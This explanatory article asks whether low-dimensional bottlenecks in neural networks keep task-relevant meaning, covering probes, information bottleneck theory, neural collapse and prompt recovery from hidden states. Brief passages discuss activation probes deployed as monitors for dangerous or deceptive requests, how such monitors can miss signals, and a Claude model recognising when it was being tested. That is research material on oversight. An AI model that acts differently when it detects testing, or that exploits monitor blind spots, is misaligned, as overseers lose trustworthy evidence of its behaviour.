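# Measuring whether a low-dimensional bottleneck in a neural network keeps or discards task-relevant meaning

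## Representations, bottlenecks and probes

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an answer by computing long lists of numbers. Most networks compress these lists at a narrow stage called a bottleneck. People who study a network often compress them again, because a list of four thousand numbers is hard for a person to interpret. Compression usually loses information. If the task is to tell whether a critic liked a film, a bottleneck that discards the critic's exact wording but keeps the verdict is efficient. One that also discards the sarcasm will cause wrong answers. Both bottlenecks may have the same width, so width alone does not show which one keeps the information the task needs.

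### Layers and the residual stream

A network is a chain of layers. In the simplest design a layer takes a vector (an ordered list of numbers) h from the layer before it, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of offsets u, and puts each entry through a fixed nonlinear function σ, for instance one that replaces negative numbers with zero:

h_new = σ(W h + u)

Training adjusts a network's weights until its answers on example inputs are close to the right ones. The weights then stay fixed, and only the activations, the numbers computed at each layer, change from input to input. The network's representation of an input at a given layer is the vector of activations at that layer, and its dimension is the number of entries in the vector. Nobody assigns meanings to the entries beforehand, so researchers have to find out whether a representation carries a semantic variable, a property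 of the input's meaning such as topic or sentiment.

Today's language models are nearly all transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a starting vector, its embedding, and carries one vector per token through all the layers. A layer adds to this vector and does not replace it. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, which works on every token separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, write the update as follows, leaving out some rescaling steps:

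h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here ℓ numbers the layers and h′_ℓ is the vector after attention has added its output. Expanding the formula shows that h_ℓ is the embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They treat it as a communication channel because it does no processing and the layers exchange information only through it. Information that one layer adds stays there until another layer removes it, so a property can remain in the stream long after the last layer that used it.

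The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, but it can still be a bottleneck because far more neurons (individual computing units) communicate through it. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one, and the later layers contain just as many neurons.

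### Probes

The usual instrument for finding out what a representation carries is a probe, a small model that predicts a variable from the activations of a larger one. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, set out the method. The researcher freezes the network, runs it on inputs for which the variable is known, and records the representation h at one layer. A linear classifier then learns to predict the variable from h:

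predicted probabilities = softmax(W h + u)

The softmax function turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training changes only the probe's own W and u and sends no learning signal back into the network, which is why Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers. The relevant result is the probe's performance on inputs it did not train on.

For a variable with two values, a linear probe computes a weighted sum of the entries of h and compares it with a threshold. The probe is therefore also a bottleneck, because it reduces thousands of numbers to one before classifying.

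Alain and Bengio attached probes along ResNet-50, a network that classifies ImageNet photographs. Probes on the raw input misclassified 99% of held-out photographs. The error rate was 94% at the first of the sixteen residual blocks they probed and 31% at the last, and it fell at nearly every block in between.

The variable a probe predicts can differ from the label used to score the network on its own task. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the example of a model trained to judge sentiment and a probe that predicts parts of speech from its layers. He also points out that a probe's score depends on the network, the network's training data, the probe, and the probe's training data. Several criticisms of probing start from this dependence.

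Probes have since been put to practical use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how researchers turned a diagnostic technique into monitors for dangerous requests or deceptive intent. The probe in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) scores each token for signs of hacking as the model runs. With 64 simultaneous users and one extra graphics processor for the probe, it reduced the model's output speed by 0.6%. Demand for such tools is growing because a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to how it reaches its answers. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, notes that Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from the AI company Anthropic, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Bottlenecks matter to anyone who relies on these monitors, because a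 low score can mean either that nothing harmful is happening or that the signal was lost, or changed into a form the probe cannot read, before it reached the probe.

### Four kinds of bottleneck

Engineers build some bottlenecks into the network. An attention layer has several parallel heads, and each head maps the residual stream to a much smaller vector, often of 64 or 128 numbers, before moving information from one token to another. The designers fix the size of this vector before training starts. That size limits how many directions a head can write in, but does not specify what information the head will move.

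Training can also produce bottlenecks that nobody designed. A representation with thousands of entries is approximately low-rank if it varies almost entirely along a few directions. Elhage and colleagues found that the token embeddings of large models concentrate in a fairly small fraction of the available dimensions. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, traces how early layers write features into low-rank subspaces of the residual stream and later layers read them from there. A subspace is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional counterpart through the origin. One of the low-rank subspaces in the older model GPT-2 has three dimensions. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) examine connections that run through the low-dimensional stream and either do nothing for the model's behaviour or harm it. Researchers suspect that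 such connections arise because too many features have to share too few dimensions.

The analyst can also impose a projection. The standard one is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most and keeps only the first k of them. Jeffrey Elman applied PCA to the hidden states of a small language network as early as 1991. Montavon and colleagues used a nonlinear version in 2011 and, according to Alain and Bengio, found that a linear classifier needed fewer components at deeper layers.

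Researchers sometimes project a representation only to save storage. Early layers of an image network can have millions of features, and a single probe on all of them would take gigabytes. Alain and Bengio therefore pooled each channel of ResNet-50 (a grid of values spread over the image) into a single number. As a result, their probes had inputs of different sizes. The probe on the raw photograph, which had 99% error, received only three numbers, one per colour channel, while the probes at the last blocks received 2,048. Some of the improvement with depth may come from this wider input, but not all of it, since the error also fell from 77% to 51% across six successive blocks that all had 1,024 channels. The pooling was applied only to the probes' input, so the network's later layers still received the whole representation.

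A bottleneck can also consist of named concepts or plain text. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of properties that people chose in advance, then computes its answer from that list. Barez and colleagues note that accuracy drops when the list is not expressive enough for the task, and that richer codes restore it but let other information leak in.

Text can serve as a less restricted code for activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation vector in words and a second copy to rebuild the vector from the description alone. The rebuilt vectors account for 60 to 80% of the variance in the originals. The descriptions tend to get the theme right but can get details wrong, such as naming a particular king when the text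 mentioned only his dynasty.

Auditors at Anthropic already use these descriptions. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plainer account of the same work, reports that the descriptions contained signs that a Claude model recognised it was being tested in 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Generating the descriptions, like running PCA, removes no information from the network. A concept bottleneck model, by contrast, computes its answer only from a fixed list of concepts, so it cannot use a concept that is not on the list.

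### Lossy for which variable, and for which decoder?

Calling a bottleneck lossy means little unless we specify the variable of interest and the decoder used to recover it. For example, a code that keeps a film review's verdict but drops the reviewer's identity is efficient for sentiment and lossy for authorship. The decoder may be a linear probe, a larger network, the remaining layers of the same network, or a person reading a description.

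Information in a representation is useful only if a decoder can extract it. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a photograph of a lion with a dump of raw hexadecimal code. The dump contains more information, but a person would recognize the danger in time only from the photograph. The same distinction applies inside a network. Each layer of ResNet-50 computes its output from the layer before, so no layer can contain information about an image's category that the previous one lacked. Probes still performed better at deeper layers because the layers rearrange the information until a simple classifier can use it.

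Writers on probing often conflate three claims. Belinkov found terms like "quality", "readability" and "usability" in the literature, often without precise definitions. The three claims differ as follows.

- The information is present. Some function, however complicated, predicts the variable from the representation better than guessing would.
- The information is easy to extract. A decoder of a stated and limited kind, such as a linear probe, can make the prediction.
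- The network uses the information. If someone alters that part of the representation and leaves the rest alone, the network's output changes.

If information can be easily extracted from a representation, or the network uses it, then the representation contains it. But a representation can also contain information that no linear probe can extract. Information left over from earlier processing can be easy to extract even though no later layer uses it. And a network can use information that a linear probe misses, because its later layers are a far more capable decoder than the probe. A poor probe score is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent.

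*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) divides the field's methods into observation, which leaves the network unchanged, and intervention, which changes something and examines the effect. Observation can establish that information is present or easy to extract, but showing that the network uses it requires intervention.

### A three-bit example

These differences are easier to see in an example small enough to write out in full than in real representations, which are too messy to show them cleanly. Suppose that messages differ in only three respects, which are topic a (0 for sport, 1 for politics), sentiment b (0 for negative, 1 for positive) and length c (0 for short, 1 for long). The three bits are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so all eight possible inputs are equally likely. The task is to report the sentiment, so b is the label.

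Three codes compress the input. "Label only" is z = b. "Packed" is the single real number z = 4a + 2b + c. "Scrambled" is the pair z = (a, a XOR b), where XOR gives 1 if its two bits differ and 0 if they match.

| Topic a | Sentiment b | Length c | Label only | Packed | Scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | (0, 0) |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | (0, 1) |
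| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | (0, 1) |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | (1, 1) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 | (1, 1) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 | (1, 0) |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | (1, 0) |

Label only sorts the eight inputs into two groups of four by sentiment and discards everything else. Packed has just one dimension but gives each input a different number. The sentiment is negative for the two lowest values, positive for the next two, and then repeats that pattern for the remaining four. Scrambled drops the length, which merges the inputs into four pairs. Its first entry encodes the topic directly. Neither entry encodes the sentiment by itself, so a decoder has to compare the two. The message is positive when they differ and negative when they match.

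## Sufficient and minimal representations

The three codes keep different amounts of the input, and information theory supplies the unit for counting how much. The entropy of a variable X measures, in bits, how uncertain its value is before anyone observes it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over the values x that X can take, each with probability p(x). In the example, sentiment is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so its entropy is 1 bit. The whole input has eight equally likely values, so its entropy is 3 bits.

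Mutual information is the part of this uncertainty that a second variable removes. If H(X|Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who knows Z, then

I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z)

With the "label only" code, z = 1 leaves four equally likely inputs, which is 2 bits of uncertainty, so the code carries 3 − 2 = 1 bit about the input.

When a trained network runs, it computes its representation Z from the input X alone, without access to the label Y. The data processing inequality then applies:

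I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

Processing can preserve or lose information about the label, but cannot add any. If a bottleneck loses some of this information, no later layer that reads only from the bottleneck can restore it.

### Sufficiency and minimality

A representation Z of an input X is sufficient for a label Y when it keeps all the information X has about Y, so that I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y). *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) gives an equivalent condition, I(X;Y|Z) = 0, which means that X adds no information about Y once Z is known. They are equivalent because I(X;Y) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Y|Z) whenever Z comes from X alone. The term I(X;Y|Z) is the amount of information about Y, in bits, that is lost in going from X to Z.

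Sufficiency is easy to achieve, since a perfect copy of the input is sufficient for any task. *When sufficiency is insufficient* (2025), a paper on identifying probabilistic codes in neural populations, warns that a "copycat" network that outputs its input unchanged would pass a test of sufficiency. A useful bottleneck should also be minimal. A sufficient representation Z is minimal if it can be computed from any other sufficient representation, which means that Z makes only the distinctions that every sufficient representation must make.

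If the input settles the label with certainty, a minimal sufficient representation carries exactly H(Y) bits. Anything beyond that is what Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, call superfluous information:

I(X;Z) − I(Z;Y) = I(X;Z|Y)

When labels are uncertain, a sufficient code can need more bits than it provides about the label. Suppose half of all reviews are positive with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.6. The best guess is always "positive", so a code that discards the whole input still allows 75% accuracy, the highest possible. But that code is not sufficient, because it loses the difference between the two probabilities. A sufficient code needs 1 bit to distinguish the two halves, and that bit removes only 0.09 bits of uncertainty about the label. Accuracy can therefore be as high as possible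 even when the bottleneck has lost information about the label.

### The three codes in bits

In the three-bit example the input does settle the sentiment, and the counts come out as whole numbers.

| Code | Dimensions | Bits about the input | Bits about sentiment | Bits about topic | Bits about length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Packed | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Scrambled | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

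All three codes are sufficient for sentiment. The label-only code is also minimal, so it contains no information about the topic. The packed code has the same single dimension but carries three times as much information, 2 bits of which are superfluous.

The scrambled code has 1 superfluous bit if only sentiment matters, but it is both sufficient and minimal if topic and sentiment both matter. Each of its two entries alone carries 0 bits about sentiment, although together they carry 1 bit. Mutual information is the same for the scrambled code as for one that lists topic and sentiment separately, because it measures what some decoder could recover, regardless of format.

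### The information bottleneck objective

*To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review, notes that most distributions have no exact minimal sufficient representation. A practical method has to accept some loss and decide how much. The standard way of doing so comes from Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, who proposed choosing the code that minimises

I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y)

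The first term penalizes each bit the code keeps about the input. The second rewards each bit it keeps about the label, weighted by β, which the researcher sets. At β = 0 the best code maps every input to the same point, and as β grows the code becomes more detailed.

When Y is sentiment, a constant code scores 0 in the three-bit example, label only scores 1 − β, scrambled 2 − β and packed 3 − β. Label only has the lowest and therefore best score for any β above 1. When Y is topic and sentiment together, label only still scores 1 − β, but scrambled scores 2 − 2β and packed 3 − 2β, so scrambled is best for the same values of β. Although only Y has changed, label only now loses half of the information about it.

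Plotting the highest achievable I(Z;Y) against the number of bits Z may carry about X gives a trade-off curve. *An Information Bottleneck Problem with Rényi's Entropy* (2021) describes this curve as non-decreasing, continuous and concave, so each further bit about X adds at most as much to I(Z;Y) as the one before. For sentiment in the example, the curve rises with slope 1 to the point (1, 1) and then stays flat. The label-only code is at (1, 1), and the packed code is 2 bits to the right of it. A code that transmits the sentiment half the time and a blank otherwise is on the slope at (0.5, 0.5), because it carries only information about sentiment but loses half of that information.

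Tishby and colleagues also derived the form of the best code:

p(z|x) ∝ p(z) exp(−β D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|z)])

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The input x enters the formula only through p(y|x), the distribution of the label given x. Two inputs with the same p(y|x) therefore get the same code, however different they are otherwise. For example, if the label is sentiment, a furious review of a football match and an equally furious review of a budget speech would get the same code.

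Ordinary training does not explicitly minimise this objective, and researchers disagree about how closely networks follow it. In *Learning Is Forgetting* (2026), Conklin, Hosking and colleagues tested this on language models, with the preceding text as X and the following text as Y. Early in training, the representations of the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo2 gained information about both. Later they lost information about the input and slowly approached the trade-off curve. Across six model families, the ratio I(Z;Y)/I(X;Z) correlated with benchmark performance. In earlier work on small networks, this late compression sometimes depended on the choice of activation function, and some networks generalised without it.

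A high ratio is evidence only of efficiency. It equals 1 when I(Z;Y) = I(X;Z), even if the code carries almost no information, and all the models that Conklin and colleagues studied held well under the full information the input has about the output. The estimates rest on single tokens and short runs of text, because longer contexts occur too rarely to count. Mutual information is also hard to estimate for large representations.

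### Neural collapse

Image classifiers provide a sharper test because, after long training, their last layer represents little more than the label. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 classifiers of three designs on seven datasets, and continued long after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images. The last-layer representations of each class shrank towards their average. The class averages moved to equal distances from one another, as far apart as that arrangement allows. The final classifier's weights lined up with these averages, so the network in effect assigned each image to the class with the nearest average. This pattern is called neural collapse.

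At its limit, collapse leaves one point per class. With ten equally common classes, the representation then carries log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits. It is minimal and sufficient for the label whenever the image determines its class. It discards breed, pose and background. It also discards the relations between classes, because the class centres are equally spaced and the centre for cats is no nearer to the one for dogs than to the one for trucks. Papyan and colleagues presented collapse as beneficial and found that accuracy on new images and resistance to adversarial noise improved as it progressed.

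Sakamoto and Sato connect the geometry to the bit count. They rescale the representations so that the longest has length 1 and add slight random noise with standard deviation σ, because without noise I(X;Z) can be infinite for a continuous representation. If V is the average squared distance of a representation from its class average, then

I(X;Z|Y) ≤ V / (2σ²)

As V shrinks, the superfluous information must disappear, but how much can remain depends heavily on how small V is relative to the noise. With σ = 0.01 and V = 0.001, which would look like tight clusters on a plot, the bound still permits about 7 bits of superfluous information. V also has to be small for new images, not just training images, and studies disagree about whether collapse carries over to new images.

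Real networks can keep information inside clusters that look collapsed. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five arbitrary pairs, such as airplane and dog, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels until it showed neural collapse. Each of the five clusters still contained two smaller ones. A clustering algorithm separated these without the original labels, and a linear classifier trained on the resulting clusters recovered the ten classes with over 93% accuracy, about as well as a network trained on all ten. The smaller clusters remained after 1,000 passes through the training data.

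However, only some of the hidden structure survived. When Yang and colleagues used the natural groupings of CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 finer classes, bicycles became mixed with motorcycles and crabs with lobsters, while buses and trains stayed distinct from the two-wheelers. The lost distinctions were the fine ones within a category, which are the most likely to matter to someone who later wants more detail. A third architecture, VGG, showed none of the hidden structure on the merged CIFAR-10 classes.

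### The cost on new tasks

If a bottleneck has discarded information that its training label did not need, its frozen representation should work less well for a different task. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with nine different loss functions (a loss is the quantity that training minimises). They then trained linear classifiers on the frozen last-layer representations for eight other image datasets. The standard loss, softmax cross-entropy, gave the lowest ImageNet accuracy, 77.0%, but the most transferable representations. A variant, cosine softmax, reached 77.9% on ImageNet but 36.7% at recognising car models, compared with 60.3% for the standard loss.

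Kornblith and colleagues traced the difference to class separation, an index that rises towards 1 as the representations of each class draw together relative to the overall spread. Across the nine losses its rank correlation with transfer accuracy was −0.93. They then varied separation directly through a temperature setting in cosine softmax:

| Temperature | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Car models | Flowers |
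|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74.9% | 0.236 | 62.9% | 93.6% |
| 0.03 | 77.5% | 0.475 | 51.8% | 87.4% |
| 0.05 | 77.6% | 0.634 | 38.6% | 78.3% |
| 0.08 | 77.6% | 0.770 | 25.7% | 63.2% |

Between the last two rows, accuracy on cars falls by a third while ImageNet accuracy does not change, so testing only on ImageNet would miss the drop. The exception among the eight datasets was one of cat and dog breeds, where slightly higher separation improved accuracy. Of its 37 breeds, 25 are also ImageNet classes, so the original labels nearly matched that task. The lower scores on the other datasets could in principle mean that the information was still there but harder to extract. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an image by the most similar examples, showed the same pattern, but they are only one more kind of decoder and don't rule this out.

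Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, compared two stages of the same network, an encoder and the projector that follows it. They trained the encoder with a penalty against neural collapse and built the projector from two fixed layers that encourage it. The projector computes its output from the encoder's output, so by the data processing inequality it cannot contain any information that the encoder's output lacks. With a VGG17 trained on 100 ImageNet classes, the average error on eight new datasets was 41.85% at the encoder and 66.36% at the projector. On the original classes, the error was 15.52% at the encoder and 12.62% at the projector.

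Collapse also helped detect unfamiliar classes. Harun and colleagues set a threshold that accepted 95% of images from familiar classes. It also accepted 87.62% of unfamiliar images at the encoder, but only 65.10% at the projector, because tight clusters leave more empty space where unfamiliar images can fall. Whether the projector discards too much information therefore depends on whether the task is to classify images from new classes or to detect that the classes are new.

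Collapse can be partial. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) studies how well models trained without labels learn new classes from a handful of examples. According to the paper, examples of a class need to draw together only along the directions that distinguish classes. They can stay spread out along the others, which leaves room for distinctions that another task may need.

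### One encoder, two objectives

The experiments so far vary how strongly a classifier compresses. *SEMASIA* (Pandolfo, Grimaldi and colleagues, 2026) changes the task itself, in two smaller experiments that accompany its collection of representations from about 1,700 pretrained image models. Both experiments use an encoder of four convolutional layers on handwritten digits, items of clothing, and the CIFAR-10 photographs. The encoder feeds a classifier in one experiment and a decoder that has to rebuild the image pixel by pixel in the other.

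With the classification objective, the representations of held-out images formed compact clusters by class. Related classes also formed larger groups that the labels did not specify, with animals separate from vehicles and footwear separate from other clothing. The classifier layers after the bottleneck added no further organisation. With the reconstruction objective, the clusters were mostly absent. Digits and clothing showed weak grouping, which Pandolfo and colleagues attribute to images of the same class looking alike. They conclude that the objective, and not the architecture alone, produces a semantically organised bottleneck.

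The evidence consists of t-SNE plots, which arrange points, here along a single line, so that near neighbours stay near. These plots show whether classes form clusters, but not how many bits a representation carries about class. If a person can recognise the digit in a reconstructed image, the code behind that image must contain the digit's identity, even if the codes don't cluster by digit. In this respect, the reconstruction bottleneck is closer to packed and the classification bottleneck is closer to label only. The groups of animals and vehicles suggest that these small classifiers were still well short of full neural collapse, which would have spaced all ten classes evenly.

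The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) treats neural collapse as a reason to train for more than the label, and argues for representations that capture as much as possible about the data. This protects variables nobody has thought of yet, but it gives up minimality, because the representation must also encode details such as wallpaper and camera noise.

### Who chooses the variables

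Older theories of compression required the engineer to define which errors count as serious, and that definition implicitly determined which features were kept. Tishby and colleagues considered this choice arbitrary and replaced it with a second variable, Y, that defines what is relevant. For a speech recording, Y might be the transcript or the speaker's identity, and the best code for one can be useless for the other. The choice is now explicit, but someone still has to make it, which fits Conklin and colleagues' remark that "compression is inherently opinionated." In practice, Y is usually chosen by whoever labelled the data.

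Writers on the subject call everything outside the chosen variables "nuisance", which can wrongly suggest that it is noise. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) models inputs as arising from both concepts and nuisances, which differ only in that the concepts have labels. A patient's age would change from a nuisance to a concept if labels for it were added to the dataset.

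Correlations make an unlisted variable look better preserved than it is. In the three-bit example, topic and sentiment are independent. Suppose instead that 80% of messages about sport are positive and 80% of those about politics are negative. The "Label only" representation, which still contains just the sentiment, would carry 0.28 bits about the topic, and a decoder could guess the topic correctly 80% of the time. That accuracy could mislead a researcher into thinking the bottleneck preserves topic fairly well. The decoder would get every positive message about politics wrong, and it would do no better than chance once the correlation disappeared from the data.

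When an unlisted variable turns out to matter, no decoder can recover bits that the bottleneck has lost. The remedy is to go back to a stage before they were lost. *When sufficiency is insufficient* observes that minimality is required of a particular circuit, not of a whole brain or pathway, and results from artificial networks are consistent with this. Kornblith and colleagues found that their nine losses produced similar representations through most of the network and differed only in the last few layers. When they retrained the entire network on the car dataset, the cosine softmax model's accuracy rose from 36.7% to 91.3%, the same as the standard loss. Retraining required the original images, new labels and access to the network's weights, none of which is available to a user who has stored only the final representations.

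## Information that is present and information a decoder can use

The bit counts for the three codes came from a table with eight rows. For a real network, the same calculation usually gives a correct but useless answer. If a network adds no random noise and gives every photograph in a finite collection its own vector, however slight the differences, the vector identifies the photograph and I(X;Z) equals H(X), the entire entropy of the input. Training can change every weight without changing I(X;Z), unless two photographs end up with exactly the same vector. For inputs that vary continuously, I(X;Z) is generally infinite. To get a number that changes with training, researchers have to blur the activations first, and much of the argument over whether networks compress has been about how they did this.

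### The compression phase

In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) studied a network whose input was 12 binary digits, so they could enumerate all 4,096 possible inputs. Its layers narrowed from 12 neurons to 2. Each hidden neuron applied tanh, an S-shaped function whose output lies between −1 and 1. They divided that range into 30 equal bins, recorded only which bin each neuron's output fell into, and calculated mutual information from the bins.

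Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby followed 50 such networks through training. For the first few hundred passes through the data, the layers gained information about the label. For thousands of passes after that, the layers lost information about the input while their information about the label mostly kept rising. This second stretch became known as the compression phase. The researchers attributed it to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which computes each weight adjustment from a small random batch of examples. They argued that once the errors are small, the adjustments are mostly noise, which wipes out details that the label does not depend on. They believed this was largely why such networks do not overfit (memorise their training examples and then fail on new ones).

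The original results already included an exception to that pattern. Networks trained on only 5% of the inputs lost information about the label as well as the input during the compression phase. A trained bottleneck therefore can't be presumed efficient without measuring it.

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019, an updated version of a 2018 conference paper), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues reran the experiment with the original code, then replaced tanh with ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The compression phase disappeared, and information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. Larger networks for recognising handwritten digits showed the same contrast between tanh and ReLU under a different estimator.

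A single neuron is enough to explain it. Let X follow a bell curve, multiply it by a weight w, apply tanh, and bin the result:

h = tanh(wX),  T = bin(h),  I(T;X) = H(T)

The last equality holds because X determines which bin the output falls in. When w is tiny, all outputs are near zero and share a few bins, so H(T) is low. As w grows, the outputs spread over the whole range and H(T) rises. When w is very large, nearly every output is close to −1 or +1, so two bins hold almost all of them and H(T) falls towards 1 bit. Weights tend to grow during training, so H(T) for a tanh neuron rises and then falls. But tanh is invertible, so this neuron never maps two different inputs to the same output. ReLU is flat on one side only, so half the inputs map to zero while the outputs for the other half keep spreading, and the estimate, H(T), keeps rising.

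The results of Saxe and colleagues also contradicted the rest of the theory. They got comparable compression when they computed every weight update from the full dataset, which removes the randomness that was supposed to cause compression. Some networks generalised without compressing, and others did the reverse.

One of their experiments, which bears directly on semantic bottlenecks, used inputs in which some entries were unrelated to the label. The hidden layers lost information about those entries while fitting the label, even as their total information about the input increased. A single curve of I(X;Z) can therefore rise while a network is discarding information it doesn't need.

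### Bins, noise and clusters

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that the true mutual information in the original tanh network had to stay constant at log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits, so the fluctuations in the published plots were estimation error. When they shrank the bins, the estimated curves flattened out at that value.

They then made the network lose information by adding a little random noise to the output of every hidden neuron, in training and in use. Noise makes neighbouring activations indistinguishable, so the mutual information becomes finite and depends on the weights. A digit classifier made about 50 errors both without noise and with noise of standard deviation 0.05, but 86 when the standard deviation was 0.2. In a noisy version of the tanh network, compression did occur, and it closely tracked the distances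 between representations. Representations of inputs with the same label moved closer together until the noise blurred them into one another. Constraining the weights to prevent this clustering also removed the compression, and the constrained network was slightly more accurate on new inputs, at 98% against 97%.

So the binned measure tracks clustering, even though it is not an estimate of mutual information. Suppose a code gives each of the eight inputs in the three-bit example one number, and at the start of training the numbers are 0.5, 1.5 and so on up to 7.5. Bins of width 1 put every input in its own bin, so the binned measure is 3 bits. Training then moves the four negative messages to 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the four positive ones to 7.1, 7.2, 7.3 and 7.4. All eight numbers still differ, so the true mutual information is still 3 bits, but the binned measure has dropped to 1 bit.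 With bins of width 0.1, it would have been 3 bits both before and after training.

Wide layers cause the opposite problem. Goldfeld and colleagues ran 10,000 digit images through a convolutional network and split each neuron's range into only two bins. A wide layer has so many possible patterns of bins that nearly every image still had its own, at every layer and every stage of training. The estimate therefore showed no compression, although individual neurons in the third layer were steadily losing entropy and the images were visibly clustering by class.

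Later work has tried to avoid both problems. *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) uses a separate encoder to reduce each noisy layer to four dimensions before estimating the information. It reports no clear large-scale compression phase, and the number of smaller phases varied between layers. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2022), in *Information Bottleneck*, studied quantized networks, whose activations can take only a fixed set of values. In these networks, mutual information is finite, can be computed exactly and can decrease.

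### Distinct prompts, distinct vectors

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a language model almost surely never gives two different prompts the same representation. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. The result holds even though language models rescale their vectors and average over many tokens in their attention layers, operations that can lose information by mapping different vectors to the same one. It holds for the vector at the last token alone, and hence also for the full set of vectors at any layer.

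The proof treats the squared distance between the final vectors of two different prompts as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, which means that a power series describes it near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that has no volume, as a curve drawn on paper has no area. It isn't zero everywhere, because some weights keep the two prompts apart. Random starting weights therefore have probability zero of giving both prompts the same final vector. The probability stays at zero after any finite number of training steps, because a step of gradient descent stretches and bends the space of weights but does not flatten a region with volume into a set without any.

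The theorem covers decoder-only transformers, the design behind most current language models, with a finite vocabulary and context length. It requires real-analytic activation functions (tanh and the common GELU qualify, ReLU does not), initial weights drawn from a continuous distribution, and step sizes below 1. The result can fail if someone deliberately chooses weights that violate it, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding.

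Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions in trained models. They took 100,000 prompts from web text, Wikipedia, code and a mixed collection, and compared the last-token vectors of all 5 billion pairs. They counted any distance below 0.000001 as a collision and found none. In the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1, the closest pair was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.62 apart at the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, extended each with every token in the vocabulary, and found no collisions among more than 343 billion further pairs. Storing the weights at 4 or 8 bits of precision did not produce any either.

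Exact injectivity must fail for some prompts on a real computer. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each has at most 2^65,536 possible values, but there are roughly 2^67,900 possible prompts of 4,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000. Some of those prompts must therefore share a last-token vector, though nobody is likely to come across such a pair.

If the vectors determine the prompt, someone who has the model's weights should be able to recover the prompt from them. Nikolaou and colleagues do this with an algorithm called SIPIT, which needs the vectors at every position of one layer. The first vector depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries candidate tokens until one reproduces that vector. Once the first token is known, the second vector depends only on the second token, and so on to the end. Gradients suggest which candidates to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens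 each, SIPIT recovered every token from the vectors of GPT-2, in 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying tokens in random order took over an hour. Recovering the prompt from the last vector alone is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for future work.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, examined where this kind of recovery fails. Their method first searches for an embedding that reproduces the observed vector, even if it matches no actual token, and then checks the nearest tokens. On 10-token prompts from web text, it recovered 66.9% exactly when checking 2,000 neighbours, and 97.5% when checking 10,000 with twice as many search steps. SIPIT was far faster and recovered all 100 prompts in a direct comparison. The slower method failed mostly on common function words, whose embeddings lie close together.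 In this model, at least, it almost perfectly recovered words with more content, which carry most of a sentence's meaning.

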